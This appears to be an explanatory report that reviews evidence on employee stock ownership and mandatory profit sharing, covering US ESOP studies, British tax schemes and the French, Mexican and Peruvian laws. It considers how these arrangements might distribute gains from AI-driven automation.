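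Taxes also complicate comparisons of profit. Suppose a company earns $10 million and pays federal corporate tax at 21%, which leaves $7.9 million. If an ESOP buys all the stock and the company becomes an S corporation, it keeps the full $10 million. Its after-tax profit rises by 27% even if nobody works differently. According to *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016), tax savings were the main reason listed US companies adopted ESOPs in the 1980s. Output per hour is a better measure because taxes don't directly affect it, though a company could still raise it by spending its tax savings on better equipment.

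### Firms before and after adoption

Researchers can remove some of these differences by following the same companies over time. If a plant has always had good managers, that can't explain why its productivity rose after 2010.

The largest study of this kind, *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity* (Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026), combines Census data on US manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015 with the pension filings that identify ESOPs. It covers 6,200 plants at 1,000 ESOP companies and 37,800 plants at 21,500 other companies, and estimates that adopting an ESOP raised a plant's output per hour by 5.6% to 6.7%. According to NCEO's *Research on Federal Datasets Finds Employee Ownership Companies More Productive*, 600 plants adopted an ESOP during the period, and the estimated increase is the total change by 2015, not a yearly rate.

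The estimate accounts for the number of employees, capital, materials, union status, location, industry trends and management practices, such as how closely managers monitor targets. If the estimate is right, a plant with 100 workers that ships $30 million of goods a year would ship about $1.8 million more under employee ownership, with the same labor, machines and materials. That is $18,000 per worker, which could cover the cost of a generous stock contribution.

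This result calls for caution because a company that adopts an ESOP often changes in other ways in the same years, for example when its founder retires and new managers take over. The ESOP companies in the data also have about six plants each, so the 600 adopting plants may represent only about 100 separate decisions. Kurtulus and colleagues report that the result held when they used instrumental variables, but this method requires a factor that makes adoption more likely and has no other connection to productivity, and such a factor is hard to find.

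They also find that an additional $100,000 of ESOP assets per employee raises productivity by about 26%. This result is harder to interpret because an ESOP's assets consist largely of company stock, which usually rises in value when the company becomes more productive. Some of the relationship is therefore probably the effect of productivity on ESOP assets rather than the reverse.

#### Small plans and large plans

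*Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (Kim and Ouimet, 2014) found the clearest gains from small ESOPs, those that held less than 5% of the stock, at companies with a moderate number of employees. Both workers and shareholders benefited. The effects were weaker at companies with very many employees, which is consistent with the free-rider problem.

Some large ESOPs also raised productivity and pay, but their average effect was small. Kim and Ouimet attribute this to companies' motives for setting up large plans, which were often unrelated to incentives. For example, some companies wanted to save cash by paying workers in stock instead of wages, or to give shares to workers who were likely to oppose a takeover. The small average effect therefore doesn't show that a large plan adopted to motivate workers would fail.

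The plans with the best evidence for higher productivity, though, transfer fairly little wealth to employees. If a company worth $100 million has 1,000 employees, a 5% stake is worth $5,000 per employee.

#### The British tax schemes

The consulting firm Oxera studied British employee share schemes for the tax authority, which had given up about £800 million in revenue on them in 2002/03. Oxera's *Tax-advantaged employee share schemes* (2007) estimates that the schemes raised productivity by 2.5% in the long run. Freeman cites this as a gain in value added per worker, but Oxera measured productivity using turnover, or total sales. A company that starts buying a part it used to make can have the same sales with fewer workers, even if it is no more efficient. Value added accounts for this by subtracting the cost of what a company buys from others.

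The 2.5% average also conceals large differences between companies:

| UK companies with a tax-advantaged scheme | Long-run effect on productivity | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5% | Yes |
| Save As You Earn (any employee can save from pay to buy shares) | 4.1% | Yes |
| Approved Profit Sharing (shares for all employees) | 0.9% | No |
| Company Share Option Plan (options for chosen employees) | 1.6% | No |
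| Listed companies | 4.9% | Yes |
| Unlisted companies | 1.9% | No |
| Turnover above £36.3 million | 3.3% | Yes |
| With other share schemes as well | 5.2% | Yes |
| With no other share scheme | −1.9% | No |

Oxera's method removes differences between companies that stay constant over time, but the data don't record whether a company reorganized its work in the year it introduced a scheme. They also don't record how many employees took part in the scheme, so a company where three managers held options counts the same as one where everybody did. Almost all the companies in the data had survived, which could bias the result in either direction.

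Some of the estimates appear to reflect more than the effect of share schemes. The estimated effect was 24% for electricity, gas and water companies, but Britain had privatized most of those industries around 1990, and cost-cutting afterward may explain much of that. The table's results for two schemes are also nearly the reverse of what earlier British research found. According to Oxera, Conyon and Freeman found in 2004 that Approved Profit Sharing raised productivity by up to 18.9% and that Save As You Earn had no effect.

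Oxera then repeated the analysis with value added in *Sharing the wealth* (2007). Across 7,633 companies, with an average of three years of data each, having any type of share scheme was associated with 6.1% higher productivity in the long run. The tax-advantaged schemes had no significant additional effect across the whole economy. This result is more favorable to employee share schemes but less favorable to the tax break, since it suggests that companies could have had the same benefit without the £800 million.

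A later British scheme, Enterprise Management Incentives, gives tax relief on stock options at smaller, higher-risk companies. Tax Journal (2018) reports that an official evaluation found the scheme increased employee numbers at its early users by an estimated 26% over three years, but had no effect on turnover, output or productivity growth. More staff with no more output would normally mean lower productivity, so the estimates are probably imprecise. Employers also choose who receives these options, which makes the evaluation a weak test of broad ownership. But it is one of the few evaluations that cover young, risky companies, a group that includes many AI firms.

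### The average across 102 samples

A meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues combined the results of 102 samples covering 56,984 firms. They searched for research published in English up to September 2013 and excluded plans that were only for executives. The average correlation between employee ownership and performance was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.05.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring 0.04 gives 0.0016, so employee ownership accounts for about 0.16% of the variation in performance between firms and is almost no help in predicting how well a particular company is doing. Suppose half of a group of companies had employee ownership. With a correlation of 0.04, about 52% of the employee-owned companies would be in the better-performing half of the group, compared with 48% of the others.

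A small correlation can still be worth money, because companies differ widely for reasons unrelated to ownership. In the same example, the average gap between the two groups is 0.08 standard deviations. That gap would be 4% if the standard deviation of output per worker across companies were 50% of the average, but 0.8% if it were 10%. The correlation alone therefore can't be converted into dollars. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that a firm with $1 million in profit could gain $40,000, but this treats the correlation of 0.04 as a 4% increase.

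O'Boyle and colleagues also calculated raw percentages from the 50 studies that allowed it, and the differences look large. Performance was 35% higher at firms with employee ownership than at other firms, and it rose by 32% after adoption. Unlike many of the correlations, these percentages don't adjust for firm size or any other factor, and O'Boyle and colleagues advise caution with them. The contrast with the correlations shows how much of an apparent benefit can come from comparing different kinds of companies, or from growth that would have happened anyway.

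Here are the correlations for subgroups of the samples:

| Subgroup | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after studies | 23 | 0.06 |
| Other designs | 79 | 0.03 |
| United States | 66 | 0.02 |
| Other countries | 36 | 0.06 |
| Listed firms | 69 | 0.03 |
| Private firms | 21 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Efficiency, such as output per worker or return on assets | 43 | 0.05 |
| Growth, including stock returns | 21 | 0.03 |
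| Other measures, such as net profit | 34 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Only the contrast between the United States and other countries is statistically significant. The before-and-after studies are reassuring, because if selection alone explained the correlation, it should have been smaller in them than in the cross-sectional studies. But even in before-and-after studies, firms don't adopt employee ownership at random, and O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that readers should assume correlation, not causation.

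The result for private firms is disappointing because an ESOP can own an entire private company. But it is based on only 5,932 firms, and the 2026 Census study, which includes many private companies, points to a larger effect. In the 37 samples that reported the percentage of the company that employees owned, the correlation did not rise with that percentage. Journal articles had a higher average correlation than unpublished work and books (0.05 against 0.02), which could mean that journals prefer positive results, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a standard correction for missing studies left the overall average unchanged.

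Studies of cash profit sharing have similar results. *Is Profit Sharing Productive?* combines 355 estimates from 56 studies, corrects for the tendency to publish positive results, and still finds that profit sharing is associated with higher productivity on average. The association is stronger in cooperatives and where more workers belong to a union.

### Layoffs, turnover and survival

For workers worried about AI, job security may matter more than productivity. Freeman reports that in the General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults, 2.3% of employee-owners had been laid off in the past year, compared with 9.9% of workers at firms without employee ownership. These figures combine the 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2014 surveys. In newer figures from Blasi and Kruse, for 2014, 2018 and 2022, the layoff rates were 0% for ESOP employees and 6% for others.

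These averages are unadjusted. Owners probably are older, have longer tenure and work at larger companies, any of which could lower their risk of a layoff. The way the survey classifies people may also produce part of the gap, because most ESOPs admit workers only after about a year of service. A machinist who loses a job in March, starts at an ESOP company in June and is surveyed in the fall counts as a laid-off worker without an ESOP. Almost nobody can have both a recent layoff and a new ESOP account, which may be why the newer figure is zero.

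Kurtulus and Kruse followed US companies from 1999 to 2011 in *How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?* *Does employee ownership improve performance?*, a research review from the German labor economics institute IZA, reports that firms with employee ownership cut employment less in both recessions than similar firms without it. Their productivity advantage also shrank in recessions, as one would expect if they kept workers on when there was less for them to do.

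According to the Kenan Institute, the same research shows that small firms with employee ownership grow more slowly outside recessions, a drawback that advocates mention less often. The institute suggests that firms reluctant to lay people off in bad times are also reluctant to hire in good ones. In a hypothetical example, two companies each start with 100 workers. The first cuts 10 jobs in a recession and then expands its workforce by 4% a year, while the second, which is employee-owned, cuts 4 jobs and expands by 2.5% a year. Five years after the recession, both have about 109 workers. Six people at the second company kept jobs they would have lost at the first, but outsiders had fewer openings there.

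In a study cited by NCEO, which promotes employee ownership, ESOP companies were also three to four times as likely as other companies to retain staff during the pandemic, and 26.9% of them cut pay, compared with 57.3% of other companies. Selection is a particular concern with differences this large, because the companies chose their own form of ownership.

The differences in survival are large as well. IZA's review reports that listed US companies with employee ownership were about 20% more likely than closely matched companies to survive a 12-year period. Private companies with employee ownership were half as likely as comparable ones to go bankrupt or close. Worker cooperatives had high survival rates in Britain, France and Uruguay. Matching accounts only for traits that researchers can observe, and stable companies may be more likely to adopt employee ownership. A private company that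 owes no federal income tax also has more cash to get through a bad year, so part of the private companies' advantage may come from the tax exemption.

As with Weitzman's argument about hiring, findings from a temporary slump may not apply to automation. Workers' influence or a culture of loyalty might protect a bookkeeper whose job AI can permanently take over, but evidence from recessions can't establish that either would.

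### Ownership and voice

Workers can also have a say in their company without owning any of it. Freeman points to the many European countries that require works councils, elected bodies that take part in workplace decisions, and to Germany, which reserves seats for workers on the boards of larger companies. Studies of employee ownership often mix ownership with having a say, because companies that share ownership are also more likely to involve workers in decisions. In Blasi and Kruse's figures, 38% of ESOP employees had employee involvement teams, compared with 27% of workers without stock in their employer.

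Workers' say in decisions seems to account for a good part of the benefit of employee ownership. Rutgers' *Can Employee Ownership Strengthen Business Performance?* reports that studies that don't account for workplace practices generally find that ownership alone has a modest or unclear effect, and that the strongest results come from companies where workers have information, teams and a meaningful say. IZA's review reaches mostly the same conclusion, but it also cites research in which majority employee ownership was associated with higher productivity even where workers had little involvement in decisions.

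Turnover follows the same pattern. Blasi and Kruse report that voluntary turnover fell from about 13% a year to about 2% where companies combined employee ownership with a supportive culture. The data come from 230,465 employee surveys at 780 companies that had applied for *Fortune*'s list of the best companies to work for. Companies with unhappy employees rarely apply, so the result describes differences among fairly good employers. According to IZA's review, workers who have group incentives such as stock but little training, job security or involvement may be less satisfied and more likely to plan to leave. They may see the stock as an attempt to shift financial risk onto them.

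Voice may matter partly because it makes employee-owners more willing to monitor each other. In a survey of more than 40,000 workers, respondents were most likely to say they would act against a slacking colleague when they had training, belonged to an involvement team and felt secure in their jobs. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior. A company that announces layoffs because of AI removes that job security.

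Freeman describes German research which found that industries that installed more robots kept their existing workers but hired fewer new ones, with no clear effect on total employment. He attributes this to the German system of labor relations, in which workers have considerable power but usually little stock. The study compares industries and regions, not companies with and without works councils, so his explanation is an inference. If it is correct, voice without ownership can protect current workers' jobs and leave fewer openings for everyone else, as employee ownership did in the American recessions.

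### Investment, innovation and AI

Employee-owners might invest less than other owners because they have more to lose from a failed project. O'Boyle and colleagues quote Meade's point that a property owner can spread money over many companies, but a worker can't put "small bits of effort" into many different jobs. They cite a 2000 study by Gamble that links higher employee ownership to lower spending on research and development, and a 2006 study by Faleye and colleagues that links it to a preference for lower risk. However, a survey of 25,014 workers at a single company linked innovation to shared ownership and profit, along with good workplace practices. O'Boyle and colleagues' meta-analysis also found no significant difference between employee ownership's effects on efficiency and on growth, which is evidence that it does not generally make companies too risk-averse to expand.

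*Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste 2026) provides the newest evidence on investment. It compares Italian companies whose workers bought a majority stake with similar companies that restructured but kept conventional owners. Base wages fell by 9% at the worker-owned companies, but profit-based payments made up for the loss. Benveniste found no evidence of lower productivity or reduced investment, which counts against the fear that workers in control will take the profits for themselves and neglect investment. The comparison group is well chosen because both kinds of company were restructuring. But workers who buy a company in trouble may be unusually committed to it, and a modest fall in investment could go undetected if there were few buyouts to compare.

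Direct evidence on AI is thin. The large Census study's data end in 2015, Kurtulus and Kruse's data end in 2011, and O'Boyle and colleagues' literature search ends in 2013, so none of these studies covers how employee-owned companies use generative AI. The Census estimate also controls for each plant's capital. This is sensible for testing whether people work better, but it would leave out much of any gain that came from employee-owners accepting more machines.

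*Is Profit Sharing Productive?* finds that profit sharing works better in combination with capital investment. This may be because workers who receive part of the gain make more effort to get new equipment running properly. If this carried over to AI, sharing profit could make adoption smoother, but the finding is only limited evidence because it covers investment in general, not AI specifically, and profit sharing rather than stock.

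### Would later adopters gain as much?

Proposals to spread employee ownership depend on companies that have so far chosen not to adopt it. Freeman warns that past results may not carry over to these companies. Companies that expect the largest benefit are likely to adopt first, even with limited tax breaks, and those that need a bigger subsidy probably expect to benefit less.

Suppose running an ownership plan costs a company 2% of its output. One company expects employee ownership to raise output by 6% and adopts the plan without help. Another expects a gain of only 1%, so it adopts the plan only if the government covers the rest of the cost. A study of the first company would find a gain of 6%, but a study of both would find an average gain of 3.5%. The subsidized plan would raise output by 1% at a cost of 2%, though the government might still consider the subsidy worthwhile if its aim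 was to distribute wealth.

This reasoning assumes that companies know what they would gain. Many owners may never have looked into selling to their employees, and owners of private companies often sell because they are retiring, which has little to do with how well the staff would respond. O'Boyle and colleagues also found that the measured effect has grown over the years, whereas Freeman's argument would suggest a decline. They take this as a sign that companies have learned to run their plans better. It could also reflect changes in which companies and countries researchers studied. American ESOPs have had tax advantages since the 1970s, so existing estimates already include many companies that set up plans partly for the tax break.

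Experiments would settle more of this than additional comparisons of firms can. IZA's review describes laboratory experiments in which people randomly assigned to groups that worked like employee-owned firms were more productive. Since the participants didn't choose their groups, selection can't explain the result, but a few hours in a laboratory are a poor substitute for years at a company. In one field experiment, random assignment to profit sharing improved performance and reduced turnover. According to the review, there are no known comparable field experiments on employee ownership.

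The most automated companies may differ from past adopters of employee ownership even more than the reluctant companies do. Oxera notes that there is little point in giving people incentives for results they have little control over. Workers in the manufacturing plants of 2010 to 2015 still had a great deal of control over the factory's hourly output, and most of them would have less in a plant that AI largely ran.

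## What happened where the law required profit sharing

A legal mandate avoids much of the selection problem, because companies don't choose whether to share profit. When a law covers every company above a certain size, companies just above and just below that size should otherwise be fairly similar. France, Mexico and Peru all require companies to share profit. The payments give workers income but no votes, so these laws provide better evidence on who ends up with the money than on the effects of ownership.

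### The French formula

In August 1967, President Charles de Gaulle ordered French companies with more than 100 employees to share profit. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar, 2023) reports that companies were then modernizing their equipment ahead of competition from the European common market, and paid for it partly by holding wages down. The government wanted workers to benefit from the new machines without taking away the cash companies needed to buy them.

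The formula has not changed since:

workers' share = ½ × (wages ÷ value added) × (net profit − 5% of equity)

Lawmakers considered 5% of equity (the money shareholders have put into the business or left there) a fair return for shareholders. They split the remaining profit, called excess profit, in half. They then multiplied the workers' half by the wage share of value added (sales minus purchases from other companies) to reflect labor's contribution to production.

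Suppose a company with 120 employees has €10 million of value added, €6 million of which goes to wages. It has €10 million of equity and makes €1.5 million after tax. Shareholders keep the first €500,000, which is 5% of equity, leaving €1 million of excess profit. Half of that is multiplied by wages' 60% share of value added, so the workers get €300,000. Companies usually divide the money roughly in proportion to pay, so each worker gets a bonus of about 5% of pay, or €2,500 for someone who earns €50,000.

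In 2024, French companies paid €11.4 billion under this scheme to 5.8 million workers, an average of €1,959 each, according to Cercle de l'Épargne's *Plus de 10 millions de salariés concernés par l'épargne salariale en France* (2026). About three in ten private-sector workers outside farming received a payment.

### The 1990 reform

In November 1990, Parliament lowered the threshold from 100 employees to 50, starting in 1991. Nimier-David and colleagues used this change to measure the mandate's effects. They combined the tax records of 11,374 companies from 1985 to 1997 with the pay records of 128,824 workers.

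The reform applied to companies that had 55 to 85 employees in 1989 and 1990. The study compares them with companies that had 35 to 45 employees, which were mostly exempt before and after the reform, and with companies that had 120 to 300, most of which already had to share profits. Both comparisons are necessary because France had a recession in 1992 and 1993. If the recession had hurt smaller companies more, a comparison with large companies alone could have made that look like an effect of the law. Before 1991, wages, profits and productivity followed similar trends in all three groups.

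Many of the newly covered companies paid nothing, because they had no excess profit or shrank below 50 employees. The proportion that paid rose from about 10% to about 40%.

The estimate of wage substitution based on the reform is close to zero, but a simple comparison in the same data misleadingly suggests a large effect. Wages made up about 5 percentage points less of companies' value added when they paid a profit share than when they did not. This may be because companies share profit voluntarily mainly in unusually good years, when value added grows faster than wages.

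### Who paid for it

At companies that began sharing profits because of the reform, workers' total pay rose by about 1.8% of value added. Net profit fell by 1.4% of value added, and corporate tax fell by 0.4% of value added because companies could deduct the payments. At a company with €10 million of value added, workers together gained about €180,000 a year, of which owners paid roughly €140,000 and taxpayers €40,000. On average, none of this gain came from lower base wages.

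The average conceals a difference between kinds of workers:

| Workers | Change in base wage | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.7% (not significant) | +3.5% |
| Clerks and blue-collar workers | +1.4% (weakly significant) | +4.2% |
| Supervisors and skilled technicians | +0.8% | +3.5% |
| Managers, engineers and executives | about −7% (not significant) | about −5% (not significant) |

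Lower base pay seems to have offset the bonuses that managers and engineers received, though the estimates for them are imprecise. Their base wages clearly did worse than those of clerks and blue-collar workers, but the data don't show whether their total pay fell or stayed the same. The pay records didn't include individual bonuses, so the study estimated them from each company's total profit-sharing payment and each person's wage.

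Nimier-David and colleagues suggest that employers couldn't reduce the pay of lower-skilled workers because France has a high minimum wage and collective agreements cover about 98% of workers. Managers' pay is more flexible. If this is right, employers in the United States, where most workers have no union contract, could respond to a similar law by replacing more of the wages of the people it was supposed to help with profit shares.

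Employers might also recover the cost slowly, by giving smaller raises for many years. The study has some evidence against this. In the late 1980s, about 20 years after the original law, base wages were no lower at companies just above 100 employees than at those just below. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies of different sizes may differ in other ways.

The bonus was also fairly dependable. A company with excess profit one year had an 80% chance of having it again the next, and profit sharing made workers' year-to-year pay changes only about 2% more variable. By the study's estimate, a moderately cautious worker would value €1 of profit share as much as 89 cents of guaranteed pay.

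Because profits persist, the same workforces also benefit year after year. Cercle de l'Épargne reports that French profit-sharing and workplace savings schemes, including voluntary ones, together cover more than 80% of workers in finance but only a quarter in hotels and restaurants. Coverage is about 26% in the lowest-paying companies and above 70% in better-paying ones. The compulsory scheme seems to reduce inequality within companies, but a cleaner who works for a contractor with thin margins gets little from it.

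### Productivity and investment

The reform did not make companies more productive. Nimier-David and colleagues measured productivity in eight ways, and with the first measure they can rule out a gain of more than 0.25% across the newly covered companies. Only about 30% of these companies began sharing profits because of the reform, so the gain at those companies could have been larger, perhaps up to 0.8%. Earlier studies of voluntary profit sharing typically found gains of 3–5%. The mandate also had no detectable effect on sick leave or overtime.

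Selection may have inflated the earlier estimates. Workers may also put in more effort when an employer chooses to share profit, but not when the law requires it. Nimier-David and colleagues take that possibility seriously and consider the productivity finding the least likely to apply in other settings. Either way, governments should not expect harder work to cover the cost of a mandate.

The French scheme also mostly avoided discouraging investment, as a tax on profit might. The study compared the newly covered companies with smaller companies and, separately, with larger ones on five measures of investment and capital. Two of the ten comparisons showed a clearly significant decline, and neither decline appeared against the other comparison group. The 5% deduction helps explain why the scheme had little effect on investment. If investors require a 5% return on a new machine, one that earns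 exactly 5% creates no excess profit, so the company owes workers nothing on it. Investors in the 1990s wanted about 13%, by the study's calculation, so some discouragement remained. But shareholders' equity financed only about a sixth of these companies' assets, and the study estimates that the scheme raised the total cost of using capital by only about 2%.

Peru's results were worse than France's. Its law requires profit sharing at companies with more than 20 permanent employees at the end of the year. *An evaluation of a mandatory profit-sharing reform in Peru, using quasi-experimental methods* (Tolentino, 2021) estimates that the law reduced investment by about 16% and led companies above the threshold to hire 14–40% more temporary workers, who don't count toward the threshold. The law takes a share of all after-tax profit, with no deduction for a normal return, which may explain part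 of the difference from France. Companies had also clustered below 20 employees before the law existed, so other regulations may account for some of the estimated effects.

### Staying below the threshold

Until a 1991 reform moved the threshold, French law required profit sharing only at companies with at least 100 employees, and some companies stayed just below that size to avoid it. Nimier-David and colleagues found 22% more companies with 95 to 99 employees than one would expect from the distribution of company sizes after the reform. No other regulation began at 100 employees, and the excess disappeared once the threshold moved.

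Companies evidently saw the scheme as a net cost, even though the payments were then free of payroll tax. In 1989, when the scheme was voluntary for companies with 35 to 85 employees, only 6.8% of them used it. Both points fit Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's prediction that companies won't share profit voluntarily.

The companies seem to have avoided hiring rather than hidden workers. If they had underreported their headcount but reported wages honestly, wages per reported employee should have jumped just below 100 employees. There was no such jump, and payroll records roughly matched the reported headcounts. The study estimates that the threshold reduced employment at affected companies by up to 1.67%. Profit per employee was higher just below the threshold than just above it, which makes sense because the most profitable companies had the most to lose by crossing it.

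After the reform, companies with about 46 to 57 employees became more likely to have fewer than 50 the following year. The study found no sign that companies avoided the scheme by reducing or hiding their profits. Workers had a direct interest in checking the accounts, and some works councils hired accountants to do it.

### The extension to smaller companies

France is testing a requirement that companies with 11 to 49 employees share value with their workers if profit has been at least 1% of sales for three years in a row, according to Ministère du Travail's *Expérimentation d'une nouvelle obligation de partage de la valeur dans les entreprises* (2024). The trial applies to financial years starting in 2025 or later and ends in November 2028.

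Instead of using the 1967 formula, these companies can choose another profit-sharing agreement, contribute to a workplace savings plan or pay a one-time "value-sharing bonus". The law sets no minimum for the contribution or the bonus, so a company could meet the requirement by paying a few hundred euros per person. An employer can also limit the bonus to people who earn less than three times the minimum wage.

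Natixis Interépargne (2026), which manages workplace savings plans, reports that half of companies with 11 to 49 employees use the one-time bonus, while six in ten workers would prioritize formal profit sharing. No official evaluation of the trial seems to exist yet. The same law, *Loi n° 2023-1107 du 29 novembre 2023* (Journal officiel, 2023), also orders the government to report on possible changes to the 1967 formula.

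### Mexico

Mexico's rule is simpler and, on paper, more generous. Its constitution gives workers a share of their employer's taxable profit, currently 10%. Companies divide half of the money equally and half in proportion to wages. The rule applies to companies with annual sales of about $15,000 or more, so a company can't avoid it by having few employees.

Companies avoided sharing profits by having no employees of their own. BDO's *Mexico Enacts Far-Reaching Labor Reform That Addresses Outsourcing Arrangements* describes a common structure in which an international group set up two Mexican companies, one of them a "services" company that employed the staff. Suppose a manufacturer with 500 workers makes 100 million pesos of taxable profit. It owes them 10% of that, or 10 million pesos, an average of 20,000 each. If it moves them to a services company that charges only slightly more than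 its wage costs and makes 2 million pesos, the workers get 200,000 pesos in total, or 400 each. The manufacturer no longer has employees, so it doesn't have to share the remaining profit.

Research by Mexico's central bank and the University of Zurich concluded that a considerable number of companies had used outsourcing to avoid profit sharing, according to *Mexico's Ban on Outsourcing Revealed Massive Profit-Sharing Evasion* (Bojórquez Robles, 2025). *Outsourcing Reform*, from Mexico's Ministry of Finance, estimated that at least 6,000 companies were using subcontracting to evade up to 21 billion pesos in taxes.

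Mexico's 2021 reform banned companies from supplying staff to one another, even within the same corporate group. International Tax Review's *The transactional impact of Mexico's labour reform* explains that companies can still buy specialized services outside their main business from registered suppliers. In exchange, the reform capped each worker's profit share at three months' salary or the average of their last three profit shares, whichever is higher.

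*Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes* (Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues, 2026) found that the ban reduced outsourcing. A 2024 version by Estefan and colleagues also found that wages rose without a fall in output or employment, but that companies invested less and were more likely to go out of business. These are effects of the whole reform, which also changed who had to pay social security and other benefits, so they can't be attributed to profit sharing alone.

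The cap would matter most at a highly automated company. If a new company made a profit of 1 billion pesos with 100 workers who each earned 20,000 pesos a month, the 10% rule would give them 100 million pesos, or 1 million each. The cap would reduce that to 60,000 each, or 6 million in total, which is 0.6% of profit.

### What a highly automated company would pay

The French formula has a similar weakness, because it multiplies excess profit by the wage share. Suppose the company from the first example automates while its value added stays at €10 million and its average wage at €50,000. Interest and the wear on its equipment account for €2 million of the value added, and the corporate tax rate is 25%.

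| Employees | Wages as a share of value added | Net profit | Workers' share by the formula | As a part of net profit | Per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60% | €1.50 million | €300,000 | 20% | €2,500 |
| 80 | 40% | €3.00 million | €500,000 | 17% | €6,250 |
| 40 | 20% | €4.50 million | €400,000 | 9% | €10,000 |
| 10 | 5% | €5.63 million | €128,000 | 2% | €12,800 |

The total payment to workers rises at first, because excess profit grows faster than the wage share falls, and later shrinks. From the first row to the last, profit almost quadruples but the total payment falls by more than half. Each remaining worker still gets five times as much as before.

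There is also a limit on how well they can do. Dividing both sides of the formula by wages gives:

bonus ÷ pay = ½ × (excess profit ÷ value added)

The bonus is normally less than half of a worker's pay, however profitable the company is, because excess profit is normally less than value added. An AI company with a €100 million payroll would owe less than €50 million even if its profit were €10 billion. The amount depends on the payroll, as does the tax limit on ESOP contributions.

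The last two rows of the table also overstate what the law requires. With 40 employees, the company would be below the threshold and would only have to adopt one of the schemes in the 2025 trial, with no minimum payment. With ten, it would owe nothing. At 50 employees, the formula would require about €450,000 a year, so eliminating one more €50,000 job could save the company about €500,000 a year, including the salary. In 1990, a company had to give up growth to stay below the threshold, but a company that can use AI instead of hiring may be able to stay below it while giving up very little.

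France's profit-sharing obligation now begins only after a company has had at least 50 employees for five calendar years in a row. A fast-growing AI company that reached 50 in 2024 would first have to share its profit for 2029, even if it had thousands of employees by then. The formula also counts only profit taxable in France, so a foreign AI company would share little if it earned most of its profit elsewhere.

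A government could fix much of this by basing the threshold on profit and dropping the wage share from the formula. If the company in the table always paid 20% of its net profit, as it does in the first row, the last ten workers would share €1.13 million, or about €113,000 each, but the 110 people who had lost their jobs would still get nothing. France also caps individual payments, at €34,776 for 2024 according to the Ministère de l'Économie's *Épargne salariale* (2024), so the ten workers would have to wait years for much of their share.

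## Who gains wealth: household surveys and simulations

Profit sharing adds to a worker's income for a year, but stock can accumulate over a career. The main American source on how much employee-owners have accumulated is the General Social Survey. About every four years, it asks a random sample of workers whether they own stock in their employer and roughly how much cash they would get if they sold it.

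### What employee-owners hold

In 2014, 19.5% of private-sector workers owned stock in their employer. According to Freeman, these workers held an average of $45,342 in stock, but the median was $10,000. At the median, the stock was worth 23% of a year's salary. Four in five workers owned none, so the average across all private-sector workers was about $8,800 and the median was zero.

The share of workers who own company stock did not grow between 2002 and 2022. It was 21.2% in 2002, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Data: 20M Employees Own Company Stock*, and 17.5% in 2010, according to NCEO's *Employee Ownership in the 2010 General Social Survey*. Blasi and Kruse (2024) report that it was 20% in 2018 and 17.5%, or 24.5 million workers, in 2022. The average holding did grow, to $75,205 in 2018, according to NCEO's *New Data on Employee Ownership from the General Social Survey*. But the average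 can rise a lot without much change for the typical owner, and the median rose only from $8,000 in 2002 to $10,000 in 2014, according to NCEO's tables.

These dollar figures are rough because many owners don't know what their stock is worth. In the 2002 and 2006 surveys, 30% of the people who said they owned stock gave no value for it (Buchele, Kruse and colleagues 2009, *Show Me the Money*). People who don't know the value of their stock probably own less than those who do, so the averages are probably too high.

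ESOP accounts are larger. Blasi and Kruse give these averages, the first three from pension filings for 2022 and the last two from the 2014, 2018 and 2022 surveys combined:

| Group | Average per person | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Private-company ESOPs | $164,000 | All plan assets |
| Listed companies, mostly with the ESOP inside a 401(k) savings plan | $134,000 | All plan assets, of which about $18,000 is company stock |
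| Listed companies with a separate ESOP | $125,000 | All plan assets |
| ESOP members aged 55 or over, or with at least ten years' service | $315,000 | Wealth in the ESOP |
| Owners under equity plans other than ESOPs | $91,000 | Company stock |

Only about half of the $164,000 is employee ownership. According to Blasi's Senate testimony, private-company ESOPs held $477 billion, of which $232 billion was company stock, so the average stake in the employer was closer to $80,000. That is still a lot of money for people who mostly paid nothing for it, but the typical account is probably much smaller than the average.

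### Why the typical holding is so much smaller

The best data on who gains wealth from employee ownership are old. Buchele and colleagues used surveys of more than 41,000 employees at 14 companies, conducted between 2001 and 2005. The companies had volunteered, and Buchele and colleagues call them "more exemplary than representative". Nine were majority-owned through an ESOP or a similar arrangement. Employee-owners at those nine had an average holding of $85,926 and a median of $22,767, in 2006 dollars.

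Length of service accounts for about half of that gap. ESOP accounts grew by roughly $8,400 per year of service, so someone with two years at the company would have about $17,000 and someone with twenty years about $168,000, even if the plan treated them identically. Much of the inequality at any one time is therefore harmless, provided newer workers can stay long enough to build up similar balances. A worker who loses their job to AI after five years would leave with about $42,000, compared with $252,000 after thirty years.

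Pay accounts for much of the rest. ESOPs usually allocate stock in proportion to salary, and managers at the nine companies held $208,190 on average, compared with $63,874 for everyone else. Differences in length of service explained only 9% of that gap, because managers had not worked there much longer than the people they managed.

Which company a person works for matters at least as much, and a janitor at a company whose stock rises sharply can do better than a manager at one whose stock doesn't. At the nine companies, the average holding per owner ranged from $7,877 to $239,139, a thirtyfold difference that has little to do with how hard any one person worked. In five other plans in the study, which gave stock options to most of the staff, the median option holder had $93,383 and the median non-manager had $80,042.

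Private equity firms have recently introduced their own employee ownership plans, which pay out when a company does well. Rouen and Weiss (2026), in *The Management Practices That Make Employee Ownership Pay Off*, count more than $1.3 billion paid to 41,000 non-executive employees since 2022. That averages about $32,000 each, but the figure excludes employees whose companies have not paid out.

### Who is missing

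Employee ownership plans can narrow the wealth gap only for workers whose employers offer them, and low-paid workers are much less likely to own company stock. The Employee Ownership Foundation's *Employee Ownership Reduces Wealth Inequality* reports that 7.1% of employees from low-income families were employee-owners, compared with more than 30% in the top quarter of the income distribution.

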